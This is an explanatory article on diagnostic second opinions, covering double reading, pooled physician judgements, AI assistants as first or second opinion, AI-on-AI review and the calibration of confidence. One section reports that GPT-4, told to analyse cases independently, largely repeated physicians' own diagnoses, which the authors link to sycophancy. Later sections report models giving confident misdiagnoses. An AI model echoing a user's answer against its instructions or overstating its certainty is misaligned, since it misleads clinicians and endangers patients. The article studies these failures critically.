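When clinicians use reflection, time-outs and checklists, they mostly re-examine their own thinking. A physician who reconsiders a diagnosis usually still has the same knowledge and the same first impression, which may be why Lambe's students seldom changed their minds. A colleague may know of a disease the physician has never seen, or may not have started with the same idea. But a second opinion takes the colleague's time and often leads to more tests and a longer wait for treatment.

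A second opinion does not correct errors by itself. Suppose two physicians are each wrong in 20 of 100 cases, each case has only two possible answers, and their errors are independent. Both will be wrong in four cases, and exactly one will be wrong in 32. If they settle those 32 disagreements by tossing a coin, they will get 16 wrong, for a total of 20 errors, the same as one physician working alone. If an equally good third physician settles the disagreements without hearing the other two, the total falls to about ten. The benefit therefore depends on how people settle disagreements and on whether the opinions were independent.

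### When a specialist sees the patient again

A study led by James Naessens, *Extent of diagnostic agreement among medical referrals* (2017), covered 286 patients whom primary care clinicians had referred to the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota. The final diagnosis was the same as the referral diagnosis in 12% of cases, more precise in 66% and distinctly different in 21%. In its press release, Mayo Clinic combined the last two groups and said that as many as 88% of such patients go home with a new or refined diagnosis. The 21% is the more useful figure, because most of the 88% were refinements, which are a normal result of referral to a specialist centre.

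The researchers could not verify which diagnosis was right and treated the final one as correct. That is reasonable because the Mayo physicians had the referral diagnosis, more tests and more time, but some of the 62 changes in diagnosis may have been for the worse. The study also cannot separate the value of another physician's judgement from that of the extra information. The original clinician might have reached the same answer by repeating the tests.

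The 21% figure is not the error rate of primary care either, since clinicians tend to refer the patients who puzzle them. Naessens also worried about the patients whom nobody refers. Care during the first 30 days at the clinic cost significantly more for patients whose diagnosis changed than for the others. Naessens argued that the alternative could be deadly, but the study did not measure whether the new diagnosis improved anyone's health.

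### Two readers for one scan

Radiology offers a cleaner test because both readers can look at the same images. *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology* (Geijer and Geijer, 2018) reviewed 46 studies of double reading outside screening programmes and found discrepancy rates from 0.4% to 22%. The lowest rate came from neuroradiologists who rechecked 1,081 emergency head scans and found four clinically significant errors. Paediatric radiologists rereading scans from other hospitals had the highest rate.

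A discrepancy shows that one of the readers was wrong, but not which one. In the study of children's scans, the second reading was more accurate in 90% of the cases where a final diagnosis later became available. In a similar study of brain and spine scans, the figure was 84%. But the second readers in both studies were subspecialists, so these results support asking someone who knows more and provide little evidence about asking a colleague of equal standing.

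When the readers have similar training, a second reading often finds more disease but also produces more false alarms. In one study of bowel X-rays, which were checked against colonoscopy, double reading raised sensitivity (the share of real abnormalities found) from 68% to 82% and lowered specificity (the share of normal results correctly called normal) from 96% to 91%.

Discussing a case may remove much of the benefit of a second reader. In a Dutch study of 100 chest X-rays, single readers found 33% of lung cancers. Two readers working separately found 46%, but two who read the X-rays together and reached a consensus found only 37%, though they raised fewer false alarms. Geijer and Geijer concluded that hospitals should weigh any benefit of double reading against the considerable working hours it takes, and might do better to reserve it for high-risk types of examination.

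The best evidence on second opinions comes from breast screening, because a biopsy can confirm a suspected cancer and researchers can follow the women who were sent home. According to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, the European standard is for two readers to examine each mammogram, with a third to settle disagreements, while a single reader is the norm in the United States. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* reports that a second reader raised the number of cancers detected in one Dutch region from 6.2 to 7.0 per 1,000 screens. The share of women recalled for more tests also rose, from 3.0% to 3.6%, which works out to seven or eight extra recalls for each extra cancer detected.

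The benefit of a second reading also depends on who does it. In *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, a study of eight radiologists, double reading with a consensus discussion would have found 37 more cancers than single reading. Two specialised breast radiologists accounted for 25 of them.

*Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) used a natural experiment at English screening centres to study how seeing the first reader's opinion affects the second reader. It covered the mammograms of 1.1 million women. The software hid the first reader's opinion at some centres and showed it at others. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman, the second reader disagreed in 38.6% of cases if the opinion was hidden and 33.0% if it was visible. When the first reader saw nothing wrong, hiding the opinion barely changed how often the second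 reader wanted to recall the woman.

Readers who can see that a colleague suspects cancer seem more willing to agree. At most centres, the mammogram then misses the extra check of arbitration, which is used only when readers disagree. Where the software hid the first opinion, 22.1% of recalled women had cancer, compared with 20.6% elsewhere, and the cancer detection rate was about the same. Differences between the centres probably explain some of this gap, because first readers, who had no earlier opinion to see, also recalled fewer women at centres that hid their opinions.

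### Pooling the opinions of several physicians

Another way to combine opinions is to apply a fixed rule, without discussion. Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019), in *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, tested this on 1,572 cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors and students solve teaching cases. Each person had independently submitted a ranked list of diagnoses. The researchers gave one point to the first diagnosis on each list, half a point to the second and a third of a point to the third, then added up each diagnosis's points across the group.

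Suppose one physician lists pneumonia, pulmonary embolism and heart failure, in that order, and another lists embolism and then heart failure. If a diagnosis gets 1 point divided by its rank on each list, embolism gets 1.5 points (1/2 + 1), pneumonia gets 1 and heart failure gets 0.83 (1/3 + 1/2). The pooled list starts with embolism, although the first physician ranked pneumonia first.

Barnett and colleagues counted an answer as right if the correct diagnosis was among the top three. Individuals were right in 62.5% of cases and groups of nine in 85.6%. Groups of two did 12.5 points better than individuals and groups of five did 17.8 points better, so most of the gain came from adding the first few members. In specialist cases, pairs of doctors from other fields were right 77.7% of the time, compared with 66.3% for single specialists in the relevant field, but this comparison covers only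 166 cases.

The result for pairs may overstate the benefit of pooling, because a pooled list can contain three diagnoses, while a person who lists one has only one chance to be right. If two people give one diagnosis each and disagree, adding up their points produces a tie, which doesn't show who is right. The improvement in larger groups doesn't depend on this advantage. When the researchers counted only each person's first choice and the group's top diagnosis, groups of nine still did 19.7 points better than individuals.

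Verification was stronger here than in the Mayo study, because the correct diagnosis was known before anyone tried the case. According to *Automating hybrid collective intelligence in open-ended medical diagnostics*, the clinicians who write the cases know the diagnosis from later follow-up, and a panel of experts reviews each case. One researcher judged by hand whether each answer matched the known diagnosis. In trial runs with a second judge, the two agreed well but not perfectly. Nearly 80% of participants were students or doctors in training. The cases came with their information already gathered, so participants could not improve a diagnosis by going back to the patient.

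Blanchard, Herzog and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting*, also found a benefit from pooling general practitioners' diagnoses. As in Barnett's study, the groups were formed only in the analysis. A clinic that wanted real groups would need several doctors for each patient, which makes an AI assistant attractive as the source of the other opinion.

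### A trial of AI as the first or second opinion

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested whether it matters if the physician or the AI answers first. The 70 participants were American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, and 39 were still in training. Each had an hour to work through up to six vignettes drawn from real patients. For each vignette, they listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against them, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Two physicians scored each answer on a 19-point scale without knowing where it came from.

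The AI was a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. In one group, 27 physicians saw its analysis before giving their own. In the other, 43 physicians first answered with the help of ordinary references such as PubMed and Google. They then pasted the vignette and their answers into the AI, read its analysis, and revised or kept their answers. In both groups, the AI could also produce a table showing where it and the physician agreed and disagreed, with a critique of each diagnosis, and could answer the physician's questions.

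| Who answered | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| Physicians, AI answering second | 82% |
| Physicians, AI answering first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The AI alone had a mean score of 87%, about two points higher than physicians who saw its answer first. The difference was not statistically significant, and the AI's mean is based on only 30 responses. The abstract gives 90% for AI alone, but that is a rounded median, and comparing it with the physicians' mean makes the lead look like five points.

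The 75% comes from the first answers of the 43 physicians who consulted the AI second. Their improvement to 82% is a before-and-after comparison, and no group took a second look without AI. Some of the seven-point gain could come from rereading the case, although the weak results of reflection alone suggest that rereading contributed little. The 75% and 85% come from different people, whom the researchers had randomly assigned in small groups.

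The three-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval from 1.7 points in favour of AI second to 7.6 in favour of AI first). The researchers designed the trial to detect a ten-point difference. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, which matter most to a patient, physicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). They also took about a minute less per case, but this difference was not statistically significant.

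When the AI answered second, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases but fell in 12. Everett and colleagues say that anyone deciding whether to use such a system needs an estimate of how often it makes physicians perform worse, and by how much. They call the trial exploratory.

The researchers credit their design for the improvement, because an earlier trial with the same vignettes found no significant benefit from an ordinary chatbot. That is plausible but unproven, since the new participants may simply have been better at using generative AI. In the earlier trial 32% of participants had never used it, compared with 8% in the new one.

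### What happened when the AI saw the physician's answer

The AI had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering the physician's answers. While reading the transcripts, the researchers began to suspect it was not doing so. They compared 29 AI analyses from each group, all on the same two vignettes, with the first answers of physicians in the group where the AI went second.

The figures that Amoei and colleagues cite come from this comparison. The AI's supposedly independent list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when the AI had already received them, and in 3% when it had not. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%. The difference for diagnoses is much too large to be chance, but we cannot tell from two vignettes how large it would be on other cases.

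The AI could still add something new, because it listed five diagnoses and so had room for two more even when it repeated all three of the physician's. But its agreement was much weaker evidence that the physician's diagnoses were right. Suppose the physician who saw the woman with the clot in her lung enters "pneumonia, bronchitis, heart failure" and the AI returns all three with a convincing argument for each. The physician will probably feel more confident, although the AI might never have proposed bronchitis if it hadn't seen the physician's list. In the trial, 97% of physicians in this group agreed that seeing the AI's recommendations had increased their confidence in their list.

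Everett and colleagues connect this to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users. Training that rewards answers people like can encourage it. Another, simpler mechanism is that a model's reply depends on all the text it has received, including any text it was told to ignore.

### Should the clinician always commit first?

Amoei and colleagues advise hospitals to have clinicians record their own judgement before seeing the AI's answer, or to have the clinician and the AI work in parallel. The Everett trial seems to count against the first option, because physicians who saw the AI's answer first did at least as well. But the AI was good at these vignettes, and being influenced by a good adviser raises the average score. Physicians who see the AI's answer first may also follow it when it is wrong, and the trial included no planted errors to test this. Physicians'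 scores fell in the trial that deliberately gave them wrong advice from ChatGPT.

The trial does show that committing first is not enough if the clinician's answer goes into the same message as the case. Software could keep both opinions independent. The program would store the clinician's diagnosis and send the AI only the information about the patient. Once both answers were fixed, the program would show them side by side, and only then could the AI see the clinician's reasoning and criticise it. This is the same idea as the word "Entered" on the English screening system. This arrangement should take the clinician no longer than having the AI go second, because the clinician writes the same answer either way. Everett and colleagues did not test it, so its effect on accuracy is unknown.

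Hiding the clinician's diagnosis from the AI would not make their opinions fully independent if the clinician also described the patient. A note saying that "antibiotics have not worked" reveals that the clinician suspected an infection. The program could instead send the AI the triage nurse's notes, vital signs and test results. The test results would still contain clues, since doctors order tests for the diseases they have in mind. Starting a new conversation for each patient also matters, because details from the previous case could influence the AI's next answer. Everett's participants were told to do this, but not all of them followed the procedure.

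An AI opinion helps clinicians most with the diseases they know least about. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) found the largest benefit in diseases with an incidence below one in 100,000, where physicians' unaided accuracy had been lowest. In that study too, physicians sometimes gave up a correct diagnosis for a wrong AI suggestion.

### Combining physicians and language models by rule

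In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) never let the physicians and the models see each other's answers. They used 2,133 vignettes from the Human Diagnosis Project, for which physicians had already submitted 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses. The researchers asked five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, for the five most likely diagnoses in each case.

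Combining the lists was harder than in a yes-or-no task because people describe the same disease in different words. A program first matched each diagnosis to an entry in a standard medical vocabulary. It then gave each diagnosis a score:

score = sum of (w / r) over everyone who listed it,

where r is the diagnosis's rank on a list and w is the weight of the physician or model that produced the list. With equal weights, this is Barnett's rule.

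The researchers set the weights on one fifth of the cases and measured accuracy on the rest, then repeated this with different splits. A contributor's weight rose with each correct answer, and rose more when the others had been wrong. Each model had its own weight, but all physicians shared one because many had solved only a few cases. Equal weights usually worked somewhat less well, but mixed groups still generally did better than individual physicians or models.

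Adding one physician improved the results of every model, although four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician. Groups that combined physicians and models also did better than groups of only physicians or only models. The physicians could help because they often knew the correct diagnosis when a model missed it. Depending on the model, the correct diagnosis was missing from its list in 34% to 54% of cases. An individual physician listed it in 30% to 38% of those cases, most often in first place.

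When both were wrong, a physician and a model were also less likely than two models to have put the same wrong diagnosis first. Wrong answers therefore tended to scatter over many diseases, while the correct diagnosis accumulated points. Combining answers doesn't give this protection when the physician and the model make the same mistake.

The correct answers were as well verified as Barnett's, since the case authors and an editorial board had set them in advance. But both studies used the same platform, so the second is not fully independent confirmation of the first. Zöller and colleagues expect smaller gains in practice because the platform probably has fewer very common, straightforward cases than a clinic. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and an average physician may have less to add to a current one. No physician saw the pooled list and decided what to do with it, so the study cannot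 show whether physicians would follow it.

### AI reviewing AI

If finding another physician is expensive, a hospital could ask another AI instead. Wu and colleagues tested this with leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on NOHARM, their collection of real requests for specialist advice. They compared three arrangements. In self-review, a model revised its own answer. In a chain, one model revised another's answer. In an ensemble, several models answered separately and one of them combined the answers.

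The score measured how many of a model's recommendations were appropriate and how many necessary actions it included, with more weight on errors that could cause serious harm. Teams of different models scored an average of 2.6 points higher than a model reviewing itself, with the same final reviewer and number of steps. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that models from different developers make partly different errors. A model reviewing its own work, like a physician taking a second look, still has the same gaps in its knowledge.

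The choice of final reviewer mattered more than the mix of models. Teams did not always beat the best single model, and a badly ordered team could do worse. This makes sense because the last model can delete a correct recommendation as easily as it can add a missing one. Using a cheaper model to check a better one might therefore raise a hospital's costs and make the answers worse.

Every reviewer received the full text of the earlier answers, so a model in a chain could anchor on the answer it was supposed to check, much as GPT-4 seems to have done with the physicians' answers in the Everett trial. Ensembles avoid this problem until the final step. Another AI scored the answers against lists of actions that specialists had approved, so the improvements in score do not show that patients would come to less harm.

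AI review is probably most useful before a human sees the advice. Omissions made up most of the severe errors on the NOHARM benchmark, and a second model from another developer could add a missing scan or follow-up appointment in seconds. AI review should not replace the independent human opinion, because models agree with each other more than they do with physicians, especially when the models are wrong.

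### Who should decide when the opinions differ

In most current products, the clinician who asked for advice also decides whether to take it. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, compared this with an arrangement in which a clinician and an AI judge the case separately and, if they disagree, a second person who has seen neither answer decides. They simulated this arrangement using more than 41,000 existing human decisions from ten datasets. Four of the datasets were medical, covering skin cancer and colonoscopy, and the others included fake videos and hotel reviews.

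The tie-breaker arrangement was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, because people tend to stick to their own answers. When the AI disagreed with someone and was right, the person switched 34% of the time, whereas an independent tie-breaker sided with the AI 71% of the time. When the AI disagreed and was wrong, the person correctly kept their own answer 80% of the time, but the tie-breaker rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time.

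In 1,000 typical cases there would be about 340 disagreements. The original decision-maker would settle about 175 of them correctly and the tie-breaker about 210. Always accepting the AI's answer would also settle 210 correctly, so on average the tie-breaker was more accurate than the original decision-maker but no more accurate than the AI.

Whether a human tie-breaker is worth having depends on how good the clinicians are compared with the AI. For a yes-or-no question, if everyone's errors are independent and the two clinicians are equally accurate, Berger's formula for the accuracy of the arrangement implies that it beats the AI alone only when

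h / (1 − h) > √(a / (1 − a)),

where h is each clinician's accuracy and a is the AI's. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the clinicians must be right more than 75% of the time. If it is right 98% of the time, they must exceed 87.5%. A hospital can lower this bar by choosing a tie-breaker who is better than the first clinician. In Berger's medical and other datasets that allowed the comparison, the least accurate participants gained 17 points more from a top-performing tie-breaker than from AI advice, but slightly less from a tie-breaker as weak as themselves.

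Amoei and colleagues also recommend sending disagreements to an independent second clinician, because always deferring to either side would undermine the independence of the check. This is the best default for decisions that can wait. The second clinician should review the patient's information and give an opinion before learning what the others thought. Geijer and Geijer describe a similar approach in a 1978 chest X-ray study, where a third reader cast the deciding vote without knowing what the first two disagreed about. This reduced errors by 37%, more than any other strategy tested, but added 19% to the cost of each error-free reading.

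In Berger's datasets, between 22% and 49% of cases needed a tie-breaker. At those rates, a clinic that sees 20 patients a day would need four to ten extra reviews daily. Few clinics could manage this for every minor complaint, but they could limit the reviews to disagreements that would change the treatment or delay the diagnosis of a dangerous disease.

Diagnosis also differs from a yes-or-no task because the third person may name a third disease, and because further examination or tests can often settle a disagreement better than a vote. If the physician thinks the breathless woman has pneumonia and the AI ranks pulmonary embolism first, someone should examine her legs and consider a scan. A colleague who reads the same incomplete notes might agree with the physician, but that would not make an embolism less likely. The colleague may help most by saying which finding would distinguish the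 two diagnoses.

The treating clinician still has to decide what to do in the meantime. If the patient is getting worse, the clinician can examine her and act at once, and should treat her for the more dangerous possibility if the treatment is safe enough. When the dispute is about how much risk or treatment to accept, the patient should decide, because being better at diagnosis gives no one special authority over what she wants.

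Zöller and colleagues suggest seeking another human opinion when the physician and the AI disagree or when the physician's confidence is low. Seeking one when confidence is low would catch some of the mistakes that the physician and the AI share, if physicians are less confident when they are wrong.

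## Confidence, calibration and feedback

Researchers have measured physicians' calibration, the match between how confident they are and how often they are right, to find out whether physicians feel less sure when they are wrong. They have also tried to improve it with feedback. They now measure calibration in AI models too, because a well-calibrated assistant could show a clinician which answers to check.

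### How researchers measure calibration

Kuhn, van den Berg and colleagues (2021), in *Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy*, measured calibration case by case. Residents rated their confidence in each diagnosis from 1 to 9. The researchers converted ratings of 1 to 3 into a score of 0, ratings of 4 to 6 into 0.5, and ratings of 7 to 9 into 1. Experienced general practitioners scored each diagnosis on the same scale, with 0 for wrong, 0.5 for partly right and 1 for right. Bias is confidence minus accuracy, so it is positive for overconfidence and negative for underconfidence. Absolute error is the bias without its sign.

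Suppose a physician is highly confident that the woman with the clot in her lung has pneumonia, then correctly diagnoses another patient's shingles with medium confidence.

| Case | Confidence | Accuracy | Bias | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia (wrong) | 1 | 0 | +1 | 1 |
| Shingles (right) | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mean | 0.75 | 0.5 | +0.25 | 0.75 |

A mean bias of +0.25 looks like mild overconfidence, but this physician was sure of the wrong diagnosis and unsure of the right one. If the physician had reported low confidence in the shingles diagnosis, the mean bias would have been zero, the score for perfect calibration. Absolute error avoids this problem because overconfidence and underconfidence cannot cancel out.

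Studies of AI models more often use the expected calibration error, which Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) explain in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*. The researcher sorts the answers into groups by stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

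ECE = sum of (n / N) × |accuracy − confidence|,

where n is the number of answers in a group and N is the total. For example, a model might give 60 answers at 95% confidence, of which 51 (85%) are right, and 40 answers at 70% confidence, of which 30 (75%) are right. Its error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08, or eight percentage points.

Clinicians can use a model's confidence to choose which cases to review only if that confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones, a property called discrimination. A low calibration error does not guarantee discrimination. A model that is right 89% of the time and reports 95% confidence in every answer has a calibration error of only 0.06, but clinicians cannot use its confidence to identify the wrong answers.

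### How well physicians judge their own diagnoses

In a vignette study, 118 American general internists diagnosed two easier and two harder cases. They received each case in stages, from the patient's history to the test results, and rated their confidence from 0 to 10 at each stage. They were right on 55.3% of the easier cases and 5.8% of the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4. More confident physicians also asked for fewer additional tests. Physicians' confidence levels therefore gave them little reason to revisit the cases they had got wrong.

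The physicians asked for more reference materials on the harder cases, so they may have noticed the difficulty more than their ratings suggest. A rating of 6.4 out of 10 also doesn't necessarily mean that a physician expects to be right 64% of the time. Staal, Katarya and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration*, suggest that such ratings may partly reflect how certain a clinician wants to be before settling on a diagnosis, which would keep the ratings fairly constant. Cases that mislead 94% of physicians are unusual, and researchers who choose them will find overconfidence in almost anyone who trusts their normally reliable judgement.

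### Whether feedback helps

Kuhn and colleagues tested a simple form of feedback on 69 first-year residents in general practice in Rotterdam. Each resident diagnosed 12 written cases. After each case, about half of the residents saw the correct diagnosis beside their own. An earlier experiment had found that this kind of feedback improved calibration on easy cases, but the cases in this study were harder. The residents' average accuracy score was 0.42.

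Feedback did not improve the residents' calibration. The mean absolute error was 0.46 with feedback and 0.42 without, and the mean bias was 0.15 with feedback and 0.22 without. Both differences could be due to chance. A resident who reported the lowest possible confidence in every diagnosis would have done no worse on absolute error, at about 0.42.

Feedback increased the residents' underconfidence in their correct diagnoses (mean bias was −0.35 with feedback and −0.25 without) but hardly changed their overconfidence in wrong ones. On the original nine-point scale, residents without feedback were 1.2 points more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. With feedback, the gap was 0.8 points. This comes from an analysis the researchers added afterwards, but it suggests that seeing their mistakes made the residents more cautious in general, without helping them recognise which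 diagnoses to doubt.

The earlier success with easy cases may have a similar explanation. Kuhn and colleagues point out that people who learn they are usually right can give high confidence ratings throughout. If the cases stay easy, these people will look well calibrated even if they cannot tell a hard case from an easy one.

Staal's experiment had a more encouraging result. Of the 125 medical interns in the Netherlands who took part, 116 finished. The interns diagnosed 20 chest X-rays, choosing from five options. One group received no feedback, another learned whether each answer was right, and a third also received the correct diagnosis and an explanation of how to recognise it. All three groups then diagnosed ten new X-rays without feedback.

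| Feedback on the first 20 X-rays | Accuracy on the next ten | Mean confidence | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 57% | 0.05 |
| Right or wrong | 65% | 64% | 0.12 |
| Right or wrong, with explanation | 68% | 64% | 0.19 |

R² measures how closely confidence and accuracy rise together, from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect one. R² improved with both kinds of feedback but remained low. The gap between average confidence and accuracy also narrowed, mainly because accuracy rose by 16 to 19 points while confidence rose by 6 or 7. The interns had learned to read X-rays better, but Staal and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the interns also became better at judging their own work. Feedback made no difference to calibration on difficult X-rays, although the test included only two.

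The choice of cases may explain much of the difference between the experiments. Staal's interns practised on four X-rays for each of the five options, so what they learned from one collapsed lung could help them recognise the next. Kuhn's residents saw 12 different diseases, and learning that one patient had multiple sclerosis would not help them recognise scarlet fever in another. This fits the knowledge view, because feedback seems to have worked where it taught people something they could reuse.

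### Why clinicians seldom learn how a case ended

Outside an experiment, nobody shows the physician the correct answer. The woman with the clot might go to a different hospital when she gets worse, and the physician who diagnosed pneumonia would never hear about it. Other patients recover despite a wrong diagnosis, which makes the diagnosis look right. Shift work and referrals also keep clinicians from seeing the outcomes of their decisions. According to Staal and colleagues, clinicians often take the absence of bad news as a sign that they were right. Berner and Graber likewise argue in their 2008 review, *Overconfidence as a cause of diagnostic error in medicine*, that the healthcare system reinforces physicians' natural overconfidence.

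AHRQ's *Calibrate Dx* (2022) is a guide for clinicians who want to evaluate how well they diagnose. The clinician chooses an area of practice, such as a disease that doctors often miss, then reviews three to five of their own cases and discusses them with a trusted colleague. They plan improvements and later review what has changed. The guide includes a 13-item form for examining how each diagnosis was made, so the feedback covers the diagnostic process as well as whether the final answer was right.

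RAND, a research organisation, is running a trial in which clinicians review their own cases every quarter. AHRQ estimates that the project takes each clinician 20 hours over two years. The trial is due to finish in July 2027. A federal filing, *Supporting Statement Part B*, describes before-and-after comparisons, which would make it hard to separate the programme's effect from other changes at the same clinics. AAFP's *Five New Ways to Advance Diagnostic Safety in Your Clinical Practice* calls it an assumption that reviewing one's own cases will improve performance.

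Clinicians also review too few cases to estimate their error rates. Someone who reviews five cases a quarter reviews 20 a year. If two of those diagnoses were wrong, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 32%, even if the clinician had picked the cases at random. *Calibrate Dx* encourages people to choose instructive cases, which is better for learning but makes the sample unrepresentative.

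### Confidence in oneself, in an answer and in the AI

When a clinician uses an AI assistant, three things can be well or badly calibrated. These are the clinician's confidence in their own diagnosis, the confidence the AI states in its answer, and the clinician's trust in the AI, meaning how often they expect it to be right. The three can differ widely for the same patient. A physician may be unsure of a diagnosis, see that the assistant states 95% confidence in another, and still reject that one because the assistant's answer last week was wrong.

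A simple calculation shows why all three matter. Suppose that a breathless patient has either pneumonia or a pulmonary embolism, that both were equally likely at the start, and that the physician and the AI make their errors independently. The physician is 70% sure of pneumonia, and the AI states 90% confidence in embolism. If both figures are accurate, the odds of embolism are

(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.3 / 0.7) ≈ 3.9,

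which is a probability of about 79%. But if the AI is right only 60% of the time when it states 90% confidence, the probability of embolism falls to 39%. It rises again to 55% if the physician is also overconfident and is right only 55% of the time when they feel 70% sure. The physician should investigate an embolism at any of these probabilities because it is so dangerous. For a less serious choice, the best decision could depend entirely on how well each party's confidence matches its accuracy.

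*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) found some evidence that better-calibrated doctors, whose confidence more closely matches their accuracy, gain more from AI. The study covers 227 radiologists who read chest X-rays with and without AI predictions. On average, AI raised their accuracy only from 90.09% to 90.61%. Among radiologists who were equally accurate without AI, a one standard deviation improvement in calibration was associated with an extra gain of 0.49 percentage points, almost as large as the average gain.

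This is an association, so it does not show that calibration training would help radiologists use AI. The association was also weaker, and could have been due to chance, when Martin used the expected calibration error instead of the gap between average confidence and average accuracy.

Trust in the AI may matter less than physicians' susceptibility to wrong advice from any source. Springer Nature Communities' *Investigating physician trust in AI systems* describes an experiment in which radiologists and other physicians saw chest X-rays with diagnostic advice. The researchers varied whether the advice was right and whether they attributed it to an AI or a radiologist. Wrong advice misled physicians regardless of its supposed source and had more effect on non-radiologists.

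This experiment made nearly the comparison needed to tell whether the physicians in Pakistan showed automation bias, and its results support Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, who doubted that they did. But it is older and did not involve conversation with a chatbot, so it does not settle the question for current assistants.

### How well an AI's confidence tracks its accuracy

Boie and colleagues asked six models 2,000 multiple-choice questions, 100 from each of 20 medical specialties, and asked each model to rate its certainty from 0 to 100. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 had the lowest calibration errors, at 0.060 and 0.063, and GPT-4o had the highest, at 0.127. Accuracy did not reliably predict calibration. Gemini 2.5 ranked second in accuracy but fifth in calibration because it was overconfident. Calibration also varied by subject, with an average error of 0.041 for questions about skin and 0.141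 for social and preventive medicine.

An error of 0.10 can come from underconfidence as well as overconfidence. A model that reports 80% confidence and is right 90% of the time has that error, so the measure does not support Boie and colleagues' claim that an error of 0.10 means at least one confidently wrong recommendation in ten. The low error of the two best models also does not show that they can identify their own mistakes. Both were right about 90% of the time, so they could have scored well by reporting fairly high confidence throughout.

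Studies that compare confidence in right and wrong answers are less encouraging. *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 1,965 questions from five specialties and found that even the most accurate models were only slightly more confident when they were right. In *Performance of the Large Language Models*, a 2025 study of a Chinese nursing exam, GPT-4o rated its confidence at 8 or more out of 10 for 165 of its 166 right answers and 67 of its 71 wrong ones. Reviewing only the five answers rated below 8 would have caught four errors and missed the other 67.

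Images and open-ended questions are harder tests. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (Dolphin and Knowles, 2026) tested three cheap or mid-priced models on photographs that patients had taken of their own skin. The models' confidence hardly varied, and its correlation with the difficulty of the case was between 0.05 and 0.18, where 0 means no relationship. Even when the best model gave its highest confidence rating, it agreed with the dermatologists only 67% of the time. The dermatologists did not always agree with each other, so not all of the remaining 33% were errors. Dolphin and Knowles still advise against relying on confidence thresholds in clinics, which seems right for these models.

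RadLE 2.0, a newer test described in The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, penalises misplaced confidence. Sixteen models and a panel of radiologists diagnosed 200 cases. They rated their confidence from 0 to 4 and could answer "I don't know". A right answer earned more points if confidence was high, a wrong answer lost as many points as a right one would have earned at the same confidence, and "I don't know" scored zero. The radiologists scored 988.7 out of a possible 2,000, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro, the most accurate model, was nearly as accurate as the radiologists, but many of the leading models made a large number of confident misdiagnoses. Several would have scored much higher if they had said "I don't know" more often.

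Under these rules, a confident answer is worth giving if it has more than a 50% chance of being right. A clinic should usually require a higher chance. If a wrong answer does L times as much harm as a right one does good, an answer is worth giving only when its chance of being right exceeds L / (L + 1), which is 90% when L is 9. But a stricter threshold makes the assistant withhold more right answers, so a hospital would need different thresholds for a rash and a possible heart attack.

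Hospitals might prefer smaller models because they can run them on their own computers, but these models tend to do worse. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) found overconfidence in every open model it tested on medical images, though larger versions were no better. In *Just how sure are you?* (2026), two small models' stated confidence was no guide to whether their answers were right on questions that required several steps of clinical reasoning. Training a model for medicine doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *DDX-TRACE* (2026), which scored how models divided their confidence among four possible diagnoses, two Gemini 3 models did best, and several medical models had negative scores.

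How confident an assistant should be in a diagnosis depends on how much it knows about the patient. If nobody has examined a breathless woman's legs, the assistant should be less sure of pneumonia than if someone has examined them and found nothing abnormal. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) tested 27 ways of estimating a model's confidence with different amounts of patient information and found their results unstable, partly because the methods must account for whether the information is complete as well as whether the diagnosis is right. Exam questions don't pose this problem because they include all the information needed to answer them.

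The evidence supports using AI confidence as a weak signal. An unusually low rating is a good reason to recheck an answer, at least for models that seldom give low ratings, but reviewers have little reason to skip a check because a rating is high.

### What confidence figures and explanations do to clinicians

Well-calibrated confidence helps only if clinicians respond to it sensibly. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites earlier medical research in which AI advice with a confidence score improved diagnosis more than advice without one. In its own study, which did not involve clinicians, displayed confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to the AI's answer. Explanations that pointed to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12%.

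An AI's confidence figure can also affect how confident people are in their own judgement. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), members of the public rated their confidence in their own decisions at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI was highly certain and 5.6 when it was not. The effect was small, but it means the user's confidence is not independent of the AI's, so a clinician who feels sure after reading a confident answer may count the same evidence twice.

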